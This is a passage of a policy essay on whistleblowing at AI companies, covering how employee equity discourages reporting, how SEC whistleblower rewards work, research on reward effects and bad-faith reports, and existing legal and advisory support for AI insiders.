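Equity can keep staff quiet even if no manager threatens them. Suppose an engineer owns $5 million in shares and hopes to sell them at the company's next share sale. If her report delayed a launch and cut the share price by 10%, she would lose $500,000, and her colleagues would lose money too. A week before the sale, she might sincerely persuade herself that a worrying test result needs another month of study.

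*Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) found that American companies gave ordinary employees more stock options while they were misreporting their finances, and that those that gave more were less likely to face a whistleblower's allegations. This is evidence that stock options discourage employees from reporting, but not proof, because generous employers may also inspire more loyalty.

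When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. It is hard to separate money from loyalty in their decision. The dismissal had put at risk a share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion, and many of them would have made money from the sale. But many also believed in Altman or feared that the company would collapse.

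Wealth can also make people more independent. Someone who has already sold $5 million in shares can afford to lose her job. Regular share sales that include former staff therefore make it easier to speak up, as does a stock market listing. Anthropic's staff will no longer depend on company-run sales once any post-listing restrictions on selling end. The listing also gives them whistleblower protection under Sarbanes-Oxley if they report shareholder fraud. OpenAI's staff still depend on sales that the company controls.

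### How rewards work

Under the SEC's programme, a whistleblower whose report leads a company to pay $20 million receives between 10% and 30% of it, or $2 million to $6 million. She must come forward voluntarily with original information that leads to a successful case. The SEC can raise the percentage if she helps a lot, and lower it if she took part in the misconduct or waited unreasonably long to report it. Awards come from a fund of collected penalties, so they don't reduce what cheated investors get back. The largest award so far, in 2023, was nearly $279 million.

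A compliance officer or internal auditor usually can't claim a reward until 120 days after reporting the problem inside the company. The SEC makes exceptions, for instance when a report could prevent serious harm to investors. The rule keeps people from profiting from problems that their employer pays them to find. If a reward programme for AI insiders used the same rule, many safety testers would have to wait four months, so it would need a similar exception for urgent dangers.

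Rewards can be very large, but most reports earn nothing. If the tester in the example had a 5% chance of triggering a $20 million sanction and would receive 20% of it, her expected reward would be $200,000. That is more than the $130,000 expected cost of reporting, but less than the $610,000 expected cost if courts ignored her shares.

### Whether rewards bring better information

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than the SEC or the companies' auditors did. They exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. The US government pays for a lot of health care, so people who expose fraud there can often claim a reward under the False Claims Act. Health-care fraud may also be easier for staff to spot, so rewards may not explain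 the whole difference. The study found no sign that rewards had brought a larger share of frivolous lawsuits.

Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos come closer to isolating the effect of the money by using differences in how generously federal appeals courts interpreted the False Claims Act. Where whistleblowers could expect larger rewards, they filed more lawsuits, the government investigated for longer and joined a larger share of the cases, and a larger share ended in settlements. If the money had attracted mostly worthless claims, the government would probably have joined a smaller share.

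Rewards might also weaken moral motives by making a report look greedy. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) describes a laboratory experiment that tested this. An employee could report a manager who broke the law at the public's expense, and in some versions other participants could then express approval or disapproval of the employee. Rewards clearly increased reporting and did little to weaken the effect of expected approval. Social judgement encouraged reporting when the public understood the harm and discouraged it otherwise. Few people understand what a failed model test means, so an AI insider may get less social support than someone who exposes stolen pensions.

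Small rewards may be worse than none. Feldman and Lobel (2010) used a survey experiment in *The Incentives Matrix* to compare ways of encouraging people to report, and found that a low payment can discourage people who already feel a moral duty to speak up.

### What a reward could be a share of

The SEC's model pays whistleblowers a share of a penalty, but many of the AI dangers discussed here involve no violation of the law. Even when an AI company does break the law, the penalty may be too small. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so a 30% share would be at most $300,000, and a single fine would not meet the SEC's threshold of more than $1 million in sanctions. The AIWPA imposes no fines. Gitau and colleagues propose a fine for retaliation, but a share of it would reward people for having suffered retaliation, regardless of what their information was worth.

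An insider can already seek an SEC reward if an AI company deceived its investors, for example about its safety tests. To reward reports of dangers that aren't illegal, an agency would have to pay a fixed amount, perhaps from a fund that developers pay into. AI companies already offer similar rewards to outsiders who find flaws. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each offered up to $25,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a method that reliably bypasses a model's safeguards.

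A company can easily judge a reported jailbreak by trying it. An agency would find it harder to decide whether a report had prevented a disaster. The agency could instead pay for evidence it can check, such as proof that a company had hidden a test result, but insiders would then have less reason to report dangers that are harder to prove.

Gitau and colleagues also mention accelerated vesting, in which the insider would receive her unvested shares at once. They compare it to the SEC's rewards, but as a remedy for retaliation it would work more like insurance, because it would pay only people who had suffered for reporting. It would also pay the most to people with the largest share grants, who may not have the most important information.

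### Reports made for selfish reasons

Rewards and generous remedies could tempt people to abuse the system. Suppose an engineer who works at the tester's company for the same pay learns that her manager plans to dismiss her for poor work. She will lose her unvested shares anyway, so she risks little by reporting a danger first. If the report gives her a 10% chance of winning the $5.2 million award, it is worth $520,000 to her on average. The 90-day presumption of retaliation that some advocates want would improve her chances. The company might pay her to leave quietly, and other employees would notice that the tactic worked.

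In an experiment by Mechtenberg and colleagues, protection led most of the unproductive employees to report innocent employers. This suggests that the temptation to lie is real, though lying is harder outside a laboratory. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips tells employers that the AIWPA would not protect reports made in bad faith. But the bill requires only a reasonable belief, so it would exclude a lie but not a true report by someone trying to save her job. That seems right, because a selfish reporter can still be telling the truth about a dangerous model. The rules of proof also let the company defend a dismissal it had already decided on before the report.

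People might also let a problem grow in the hope of a larger reward. Waiting a year for the reward to double makes financial sense only if there is less than a 50% chance that somebody else will report the problem first or the company will fix it. The SEC discourages waiting by reducing awards for people who delay. In 2015 it paid a former investment firm employee more than $325,000 and said the award could have been higher if the person had reported sooner. A fixed payment for AI reports would remove the incentive to wait, because it would not grow with the damage.

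Companies also worry that staff will skip internal channels and go straight to whoever pays. Most whistleblowers don't seem to do this. In 2021 the SEC said that about three-quarters of the insiders who had received awards had first raised their concerns internally or knew that their employer was aware of them. For *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010) interviewed 22 insiders who had helped bring successful fraud cases, and 18 had first tried to fix the problem within the company. Koch's AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has collected 6 named cases and 16 anonymous reports from AI and other large technology companies, and found that most of these people had also raised their concerns internally first.

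The SEC and pharmaceutical figures cover only people who succeeded, and an advocacy group chose the AI cases, but all three samples show the same pattern. A reward programme can strengthen the habit of reporting internally first. If someone reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats her as if she had come to it on the day of her internal report, so she doesn't lose her place to a colleague who went to the SEC in the meantime.

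There is much less evidence on whether people report in order to help a rival. The risk is plausible in AI because researchers often move between competitors and keep their old shares. An insider with $5 million in a rival's shares could profit if her report delayed her current employer's next model. An agency could ask all whistleblowers to declare such holdings, and it could examine reports from those with a conflict of interest more closely. It should not reject these reports automatically, since a researcher who has worked at two companies may be the first to notice that one of them is unusually careless.

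### Help that needs no new law

Insiders can already get some kinds of help without action by Congress. AIWI lists organisations that offer AI whistleblowers free legal advice and grants towards their costs. Each decides case by case whom to help and how much to give, so insiders can't count on the money before they report. The funds can also stop operating. LASST runs one of the funds on AIWI's list, but Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund*, a directory entry last updated in April 2026, marks it as inactive.

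An insider may first want to know whether her worry is reasonable. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets her anonymously ask questions of independent experts she helps choose, without revealing confidential information. If she is still worried, AIWI helps her find a lawyer and can introduce the experts to that lawyer. AIWI says most insiders seek support far too late.

Early advice could prevent some false alarms and some badly handled reports. An expert might explain that a result is harmless, or a lawyer might point out that the insider is about to send it to an unapproved recipient. But asking for advice can also be risky. OpenAI accused the three researchers it dismissed of sharing confidential information with an outside organisation. An insider who needs to discuss confidential details should therefore start with a lawyer, who has a duty to keep them secret.

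A legal defence fund can pay for that lawyer, but it is unlikely to replace millions of dollars in shares. Companies could reduce that fear by promising, in their share agreements, never to cancel vested equity and to let former staff join every share sale on the same terms as current staff. A former employee could enforce those promises in court, unlike a spokesperson's assurance.
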